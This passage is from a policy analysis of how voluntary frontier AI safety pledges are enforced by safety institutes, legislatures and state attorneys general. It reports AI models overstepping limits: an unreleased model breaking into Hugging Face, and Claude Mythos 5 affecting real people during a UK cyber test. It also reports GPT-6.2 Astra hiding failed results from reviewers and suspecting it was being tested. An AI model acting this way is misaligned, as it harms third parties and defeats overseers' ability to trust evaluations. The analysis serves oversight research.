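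The difference matters even more when someone decides whether to act. A resident who spends an afternoon writing to legislators might raise the chance of compliance by one in a million. That would be worth $10,000 to the country, but only about 0.003 cents to the resident. A developer that could improve its chance of escaping the rules by ten percentage points would save $20 million on average, so it could sensibly spend several million on lobbyists.

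People also care about others. Someone who cared about each stranger's losses a thousandth as much as their own would value compliance at about $10 million a year. With a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, that still justifies only $10 of effort. An employee with inside knowledge might have a one-in-a-thousand chance, which would justify $10,000. So enforcement is most worthwhile for people who care about others and have unusual influence.

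Three features of catastrophic risk make the imbalance worse:

- **Delay.** If compliance today prevents a disaster in 30 years, an economist who discounts the future at 5% a year would cut the benefit to each resident from $29 to about $7. The developer still pays its $200 million now, so its stake becomes about 29 million times the resident's.
- **Victims who do not exist yet.** Suppose that counting future generations raises the expected benefit from $10 billion to $40 billion a year. Compliance is now worth 40 times its cost, but the extra $30 billion belongs to people who cannot vote, sue or donate, so the pressure on developers stays the same.
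- **Losses too large to compensate.** A developer worth $1 trillion cannot pay for a $10 trillion disaster. If each of the five creates a fifth of the risk, each puts $2 billion a year of other people's welfare in danger. But it can expect to lose at most $200 million a year itself, which is no more than it saves by ignoring the pledge. Any doubt about whether a court would hold it responsible makes breaking the pledge the cheaper choice. If the disaster killed everyone, there would be no court and nobody to bring a case.

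Assuming a higher probability or a cheaper pledge would change every number, and developers may have other reasons to comply, such as keeping customers and staff. But the imbalance would remain under most such changes, because it comes mainly from dividing the benefit among 340 million people and the cost among five companies.

### Could today's victims stand in for tomorrow's?

AI has identifiable victims. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in 2026, it harmed a company that had engineers and access to lawyers. Parents have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children. Artists have sued the makers of image generators for training on their work without permission. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI.

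Olson's theory helps explain why these groups acted. A bereaved parent has lost so much that it can make sense to sue alone. The writers already had a union that collected dues and could call a strike. People who face a small chance of a future catastrophe have neither such a loss nor such an organisation.

The groups could help enforce catastrophic risk pledges even if they never intended to. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, and a parent's lawyer looking for evidence about child safety might discover that a company had rushed all its tests. Simmons cites research suggesting that even a failed lawsuit can publicize a cause. And if parents or workers persuade a legislature to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, an employee worried about biological weapons could use the same protection.

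However, the demands of parents, artists and writers differ from the safety commitments. A developer can satisfy parents with age checks and parental controls and still skip a test for dangerous biological capabilities. An artist who receives a fair licence fee may have no further complaint against the company. The writers' agreement binds film studios, not the developers that signed in Seoul.

Because legislative time and public attention are limited, attention to present harms may also crowd out attention to future ones. Wilson's account implies that politicians prefer an issue with a visible victim and a named culprit. A legislator who has time for one AI bill will find it easier to campaign for a grieving family than against a hypothetical pandemic, and a developer can then cite its child safety measures as evidence that it takes safety seriously. However, a politician who learns about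 AI through child safety may also be more willing to take up other risks later.

The most useful test of whether a group will help enforce a pledge is whether breaking it harms that group today. Breaking a cybersecurity pledge often does. Hospitals and banks want developers to monitor models that can break into computer systems because their own systems could be attacked, and they may learn of a failure quickly for the same reason. They are also few in number and can afford lawyers. No comparable group suffers when a developer skips a test for biological weapons, so a promise to run such tests depends much more on inspectors, employees and people who campaign on behalf of others.

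## National AI safety institutes as monitors

Testing by government safety institutes is the closest thing AI has to a police patrol. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two reasons for the state to do this work: developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and only governments can run tests that draw on very sensitive national security knowledge. For example, to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a charity would first need to know which details of weapon-making are dangerous, and no government would give it that information.

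### From access to publication

A test of a new model typically has five stages. In Britain and the United States, developers take part voluntarily, so they can refuse, delay or limit the work at almost every stage.

| Stage | What the institute does | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Asks for the model before release | Refuse, or hand it over with only days to spare |
| Terms | Negotiates which version it will test and under what conditions | Supply an earlier version, or leave on safeguards that hide what the model can do |
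| Testing | Sets the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network | Limit the testers' time, or how much of the model's reasoning they see |
| Feedback | Tells the developer what it found | Fix the problem, dispute the finding or release the model anyway |
| Publication | Decides what to tell ministers and the public | Object that details are commercially sensitive or useful to attackers |

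The terms of a test largely determine what the testers can find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test on generous terms. The UK institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August 2026. On 23 October, Anthropic published its own investigation alongside a second report from the institute.

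Testers given the model with its usual safeguards might have seen nothing like this. The episode also reflected badly on the institute, because its exercise reached people who had never agreed to take part. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests.

### Mandates and legal powers

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 the government announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. The institute has a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised this partnership as a turn towards defence and national security work.

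The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the science department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could give it that power. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The institute does not present itself as a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, it said that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wanted to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort.

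The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and has a role in the government's framework for testing models before deployment. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the framework is voluntary and deals with hacking capabilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that the White House has not published it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a developer has followed it.

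A request from the US government can have considerable influence even when compliance is voluntary. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have set up bodies similar to the British one. An international network of institutes, formed in 2024, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members compare methods and run joint exercises, but it has no inspectors and cannot require anyone to provide a model. The UK has the most to share. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its free testing software, and in mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced closer cooperation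 with its Australian counterpart and a joint UK statement with Germany. Common software makes results from different countries easier to compare, but it is of little use to an institute without access to models.

### The access dispute of September 2026

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK institute. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

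On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

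A senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic having submitted its earlier models to the British institute, unless the American reviews of those models finished in time for the British ones.

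Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. OpenAI's response is less clear. The reports treated Sol and Luna as covered by the request, but OpenAI declined to comment.

Once a company puts a model on general sale, British officials can use it on the same terms as any other customer, but by then it is too late to influence the release. They could not use Mythos 5.1 even as customers, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations.

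The White House then changed its mind, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called this a softer stance on international safety efforts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic the interruption had begun at least two weeks earlier, with Mythos 5.1. By the end of November the institute had evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Access had resumed, but on the same voluntary basis as before, and Washington could repeat its request at any time.

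The dispute also exposed an ambiguity in the testing agreement that four developers made at Bletchley. The agreement could mean that some government will test each model before release, or that the UK institute will. A developer that shows its model only to American officials complies under the first reading but not the second.

### Findings on Astra and the letter to the prime minister

The institute published unfavorable findings about American models despite the dispute. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers in the institute's evaluation. When the model acted as a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it read, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

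In 85% of runs, Astra also suspected that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, every other result would look more reassuring than it should, and the institute cannot rule this out just by getting earlier access.

On 29 November the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Their main warning was that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were "highly uncertain" about this. They told Burnham that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also worried that companies' increasing use of AI to build the next generation of AI could speed up development while weakening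 people's ability to monitor it.

The next day, Burnham read out the central warning to a parliamentary committee (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He also called for the Manchester Compact and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Few bodies without legal powers receive this kind of attention. But the letter may have changed less than the timing suggests, because Burnham had already committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems in a speech on 22 September.

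The letter is weaker as enforcement of the summit pledges. The passages that Faisal and The Straits Times quote describe the state of the whole field and do not accuse any company of breaking a promise. Some of the evidence also came from the companies. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, and OpenAI had put a value on its research agents' work. An institute that tests finished models has few ways besides company reports to learn what happens inside a developer.

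### How the institutes do on the four tests

When the UK institute has access to a model, it knows more about the model's dangerous capabilities than any other outsider, but without access it knows little more than what has been publicly reported. It also has limited information about what happens before release. The institute wrote in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development. For example, the model that broke into Hugging Face was one OpenAI had not released.

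Institute staff have a stronger motive to monitor developers than the general public does, because they are paid to do the work. But their job is to understand risks, and nobody has told them to look for broken pledges. They also need each developer's cooperation on its next model, which gives them a reason to be tactful about the last one, though the August report on Mythos 5 suggests that they are not always tactful.

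The institute influences developers mostly by publishing findings and advising ministers. It cannot fine a company or delay a release. A damaging finding hurts the developer only if someone else acts on it, such as a customer who buys a rival's product or a minister who proposes a law. The company does at least have to explain itself once a finding is published, as Anthropic did at length in October.

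Independence is the weakest point. The institute's researchers work "away from the conflicts of interest they'd face in the industry", according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), but they still depend on developers for access and on ministers for money, priorities and permission. Burnham asked the institute to publish its November letter, but a prime minister who disliked its conclusions might have kept it private.

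CAISSI is even closer to its government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage it in about April 2026. They were Michael Kratsios, who in New Delhi had rejected centralised oversight of AI, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later asked developers to withhold their models from the British. In October the White House was planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to work under the two men. That arrangement may help the centre's findings reach people who can act on them, but it also makes it harder for the centre to publish findings that embarrass the administration.

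### Voluntary access or statutory power

Critics of the voluntary system argue that a monitor cannot police companies that are free to refuse it access, a problem the Ada Lovelace Institute raised in 2024. The developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse, so voluntary testing will tend to cover the companies that need it least. The EU has given its AI Office legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models, and in September 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill.

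Defenders of voluntary access reply that compulsion would reduce cooperation. A statute can require a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to make the company's engineers helpful when testers need them to switch off safeguards, explain strange results or answer questions at short notice. A company that now helps willingly might start sending every request to its lawyers. The worry is reasonable, but a law could list the most important kinds of help, and companies that want to look responsible would still have a reason to do more than the law requires.

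The other objection is that most frontier developers are American, and Parliament cannot order a company in San Francisco to hand over a model that it keeps in the United States. It can make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but a developer might then release its models there later or not at all. The condition would have achieved nothing with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to British customers. If the US government forbade a developer to share a model that Britain insisted on testing, the developer would have to defy that government or give up the much smaller British market.

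The September dispute showed that access could end overnight, which supports the critics' diagnosis, but it gives less support to the statute they propose. The cause was a White House request, which a British statute could not have overruled. A British statute would be more useful against a developer that sells in Britain and withholds a model for its own commercial reasons, or against one based there, such as Google DeepMind. An American statute would cover far more of the industry, but it would give the power to a centre that White House officials help to run. Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, although his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

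Parliament could also keep testing voluntary but give the institute a reserve power to use only when a developer refuses, which would give companies a reason to agree terms first. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* set a more modest aim for any narrow first bill, to build regulatory capacity and scientific understanding of the risks to public safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the national institute less dependent on early access. They want it to support a British industry of independent testing firms, which the national accreditation body could certify as competent, and to research ways of verifying what AI systems do.

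### What checking a pledge would require

Even with a guaranteed right to test every model, an institute could not tell from the results whether developers were keeping their pledges. If testers found that a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack, the Seoul commitments would still allow its developer to release it, provided safeguards kept the risk below a threshold the developer had chosen. Another company could skip every assessment it had promised and still pass the institute's tests if its model happened to be harmless.

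To find out whether a developer had kept its promise to hold back a model that was too dangerous, an inspector would need:

- the version of the safety framework in force when the company made its decision;
- the company's own test results, with dates that show whether it ran the tests before or after deployment;
- the safeguards as customers would meet them, and not only the stripped-down model that institutes prefer to test;
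- a record of who judged the remaining risk acceptable, and why;
- access to models that the company uses only internally;
- the authority to publish a verdict that names the company.

Most of this is paperwork, and reviewing it takes auditing skills more than hacking skills. Somebody would also have to settle disputes over wording, like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. US government testers supplied useful evidence about that model's autonomy, but they could not settle what OpenAI had promised to do about it.

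American developers have now agreed to something closer to an audit. On 29 September six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December the White House said the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

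If these auditors can see internal records, they could check things that no safety institute can check today. But the companies will hire their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest that an accounting firm faces when it audits its biggest client. Their stated task of monitoring "model safety" also doesn't specify whether they will compare a company's conduct with its promises, or whether the public will see what they find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argues that nobody should have to take high-stakes AI entirely on faith in institutions, but the public would still have to do that if the results of these private audits were not published.

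Britain may be able to influence what such auditors look for. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If the standards specify which tests, decisions and policy changes a developer must record, inspectors will at least have records to check later.

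## Legislators and parliamentary committees

Legislators are the main domestic check on pledges that governments have made. A member of parliament can question a minister who fails to draft the risk thresholds promised in Seoul, while insurers and state prosecutors have no power to pursue that minister. However, legislators never approved most of these promises. The US Senate votes on treaties and the British Parliament can delay them, but a summit declaration does not have to go before either body.

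A single legislator can ask a question or write a letter. Holding a hearing takes a committee, and changing a budget or passing a law usually takes a majority of the whole chamber, so the stronger powers are harder to use.

### Questions and letters

In July 2025 a British MP asked the science secretary how he assessed Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments over its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was talking to developers, but she gave no assessment of Google's compliance (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She had answered a similar question in almost the same words a few days earlier.

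Committee chairs can apply more pressure because they can set a deadline and publish the correspondence. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September 2026 to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She requested an answer by 18 September. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the chair of another committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", a position that a minister can maintain indefinitely without acting.

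A question, letter or inquiry counts as enforcement if it caused a change in a document, a date or a practice. Finding out requires comparing what the government or company said and did just before the intervention with what it did afterwards, then looking for other explanations for any change.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro letter

The clearest attempt by legislators to enforce a Seoul commitment began with PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. It asked its volunteers to email their MPs about an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) came out on 29 August 2025 with 60 signatures, later 63, from MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

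Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a safety report. TIME reported that a manager explained in early April that the release was "experimental", although Google had already offered the model to all its free users. Google published a model card, its usual summary of safety tests, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added test results and mentioned outside testers without naming them. According to PauseAI's timeline, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google also had not answered when Fortune magazine asked directly whether the UK institute had taken part.

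The signatories accused Google of breaking commitment VIII, the promise to explain how outsiders help assess risks. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it.

Their case was stronger on secrecy than on lateness. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing a model's test results, and PauseAI itself claimed only that the delay broke the "spirit" of commitment I. On secrecy, Google had had five months to explain and had been asked directly. It could still argue that mentioning unnamed testers gave some explanation, since commitment VIII does not require names.

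Google denied any breach. A spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that the UK institute and others had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google told TIME that the testers included the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received the model only after its release.

The letter probably produced a disclosure. When a journalist asked about it, Google supplied information it had withheld in April. The answer also exposed a possible breach of the Bletchley testing agreement, which Google DeepMind had joined, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

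Google's practice changed too, but the cause is less clear. It published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November, the month it released the model. In December Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three firms among the outside testers of Gemini 3, which partly met the signatories' last demand. But Google had already published a longer report on Gemini 2.5 in June, before the letter. The November report also refers to the company's "systemic risk assessment", the vocabulary of the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for the most capable models began to apply in August, so they may explain the new report at least as well as the letter does.

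One signatory, Iqbal Mohamed, opened a Commons debate on AI safety that December. PauseAI UK (2026) says it helped to organise the debate, which took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot vote on the topic.

### Hearings and summonses

Refusing to appear before a committee is more embarrassing than ignoring a letter. British select committees can formally summon witnesses and demand documents, but they have almost no way to punish a refusal. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the EU, refused to give evidence to one in 2018. The Commons found him in contempt and admonished him, and a few months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. Mark Zuckerberg also refused to appear before the committee that year, and it could not compel him because he lived abroad.

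The US Congress has stronger powers, because defying one of its subpoenas is a crime. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, went to prison for it in 2024. But the majority party usually decides who receives a subpoena, and it has little reason to investigate whether a president it supports has kept his or her promises.

Committees also need to know what to ask. On 13 October 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The former staff supplied knowledge that MPs lacked, and the companies had to respond in public.

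The AI Security Institute gave evidence the same day. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as its letterhead still called it, had complained to the institute's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### "Guardrails for growth"

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its conclusions in *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to Labour, the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The table lists each gap beside the closest promise companies made at Bletchley or in Seoul.

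| Gap | Closest voluntary promise |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| No legal power to obtain models | Testing before release |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Assessments before and during training "as appropriate" |
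| No proof of safety before release | Risk assessment before deployment |
| No compulsory incident reporting | None |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Companies hold back models they cannot make safe enough |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases, such as models anyone can download | None |
| Inadequate liability and redress | None |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | None |

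Six of the gaps therefore concern things companies have already promised in some form. A law to fill the other four would create new obligations.

Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that before the 2024 election, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused the access agreed at Bletchley. In June 2026, a peer told the Lords that the AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models before their launch, and that the company had released them anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay such launches. The minister replied that the institute had tested both models before launch (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

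The committee recommended filling the gaps with laws aimed at known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also wanted the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

Twelve days later, Burnham presented the principles of the Manchester Compact to MPs and suggested that the independent experts who check developers' work might sit inside the labs. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told him that the principles echoed the committee's report. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham attributed the announcement to the AI Security Institute and to conversations with AI companies and other leaders. He had been preparing for the G20 since September, so the committee may have influenced the principles,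 but their overlap with its report does not prove it.

Ministers have since rejected compulsory testing of frontier models, one of the committee's central ideas. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed it, arguing that a British law could cut the country off from technology developed abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The day before, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, had called for independent researchers to have access to models before release. The government prefers an international agreement but says it could introduce protections before talks finish. Its formal reply is due in mid-January, since governments have two months to answer a committee's report.

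### Budgets and audits

Legislatures approve public spending, which gives them influence over the bodies that monitor developers. Metreweli put the AI Security Institute's funding at £80 million a year, compared with more than £2 trillion of annual AI spending worldwide. British MPs can usually only accept or reject the budgets ministers propose. The US Congress writes its own budgets, so it could require the American testing centre to publish its findings as a condition of funding.

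Legislators can also use funding to weaken enforcement. In 2025, some members of Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. They later shortened it to five years and applied it only to states that wanted federal broadband funds, but a bipartisan group of senators defeated it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

Official auditors are particularly well suited to checking government pledges. Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office report to legislators and can examine the internal papers of public bodies. Either could find out whether an institute had tested the models that ministers said it would test, or whether officials had drafted the promised risk thresholds. They have no general right to inspect a private developer's records, so they are much less useful for checking companies' pledges.

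### Turning a pledge into a law

In November 2024 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year to make the voluntary testing agreements binding. By February 2025 the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI, reportedly to stay closer to the Trump administration.

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights added to parliamentary pressure on the government with 20 recommendations in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), including due diligence duties for developers (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). That month, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the committee's chair, Alex Sobel. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

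American state legislators have got further. California, New York and Illinois now legally require large developers to publish a safety framework, the central promise made in Seoul. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what the bills' sponsors gave up. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills includes that requirement. Legislators in California and New York also removed compulsory outside audits from their bills, although Illinois kept them. The laws mostly require what leading companies were already doing, so they can stop a company from abandoning those practices but do less to make it adopt new ones.

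Congress had not passed its own frontier AI law by mid-2026. Its most useful contribution was to leave the state laws in force. In late 2025, after the broadband proposal failed, supporters tried to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left the provision out.

### Votes and money

Voters generally favour regulation. When YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies asked Americans about using the defence bill to block state AI laws, 57% opposed the idea, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure, the Center for AI Safety reported. But the question did not measure whether anyone would change their vote over the issue.

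Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that favours light regulation, gets much of its money from a few donors. It raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. By the following August, the network had grown to $140 million.

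Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that the group spent $8 million against him, while three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million to support him. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law without attracting the same attacks, and that the advertising seemed mostly to have made Bores better known.

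So the campaign did not replace a supporter of AI regulation with an opponent, and Bores lost even though the groups backing him spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. The result is little evidence of whether legislators lose votes by sponsoring a safety law. But it shows that a lead sponsor can attract millions of dollars of attacks that a co-sponsor avoids, which could discourage other legislators from taking the lead.

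Safety groups also outspent their opponents nationally. By late June they had put nearly $28 million into the 2026 elections, against $22 million from groups such as Leading the Future, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return for their money. About two-thirds of the safety groups' money appears to have gone to Bores's race. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that the spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

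These figures are evidence against the idea that concentrated money always opposes safety rules. Much of the money supporting such rules is concentrated too, because Anthropic funds Public First Action, one of the groups that backed Bores. A legislator elected with the group's help might readily investigate a broken pledge by OpenAI, but would be less independent if Anthropic had broken one.

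## State attorneys general and the frontier AI laws they enforce

A state attorney general is the chief lawyer of an American state, who represents the state government in court and sues companies on behalf of the public. Unlike a legislator, an attorney general can take a developer to court for breaking a pledge. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 of the 50 states.

Before suing, an attorney general can usually issue a subpoena, which requires a company to hand over documents or answer questions. The state can then ask a judge for financial penalties and for an order that changes how the company works. It can also sue without having suffered an injury, whereas most people lack standing to sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. In California, a 2004 ballot measure lets private plaintiffs use the state's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. This requirement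 does not apply to the attorney general, but it may be an obstacle for the nonprofits that sued several developers in November 2026.

A state attorney general cannot sue a company simply for breaking the Seoul commitments, because the commitments are not law. The same conduct must also break a state law. The most promising laws for such a suit are the new statutes on frontier AI, general laws against deception and public nuisance, and charity law.

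### The frontier AI statutes

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025*). The law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

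New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments that legislators passed in 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table also draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The last of these is an earlier version of the Illinois bill, and the table uses it for that state's deadline and penalties.

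| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
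| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside testers. The developer must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Separate provisions protect certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general.

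These duties would have helped in the dispute over Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because SB 53 requires the report no later than deployment. If the model was large enough for SB 53 to cover, Google could have defended the delay only by arguing that it had released the model mainly for evaluation, which the law doesn't count as deployment.

SB 53 leaves each developer to write its own framework. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the framework to retain a promise to halt development, so a company could delete that promise, break the commitment it made in Seoul and still comply.

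The penalties are also low. Amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York cut its limits by the same proportion, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In both states the penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has some duties but faces no fine under these laws for ignoring them.

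The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own precautions while public bodies check their claims. That approach depends on the state learning about failures.

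### Deception and public nuisance

Consumer protection laws can give a voluntary promise legal consequences. If a developer falsely tells customers that it watches its dangerous experiments constantly, it can be liable for misleading people, even though it was free to say nothing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used this reasoning outside AI. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co., Formerly Known as 23andMe*, he accused the genetic testing company of making misleading statements about its security before a data breach.

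A Seoul commitment is harder to challenge as deceptive than a factual claim about security. A company that promised to hold back dangerous models and later changed its mind did not necessarily lie when it made the promise. A promise to act "responsibly" is probably too vague to mislead anyone. Attorneys general have the strongest case against specific statements about what a company already does, such as a claim that outsiders have tested a model.

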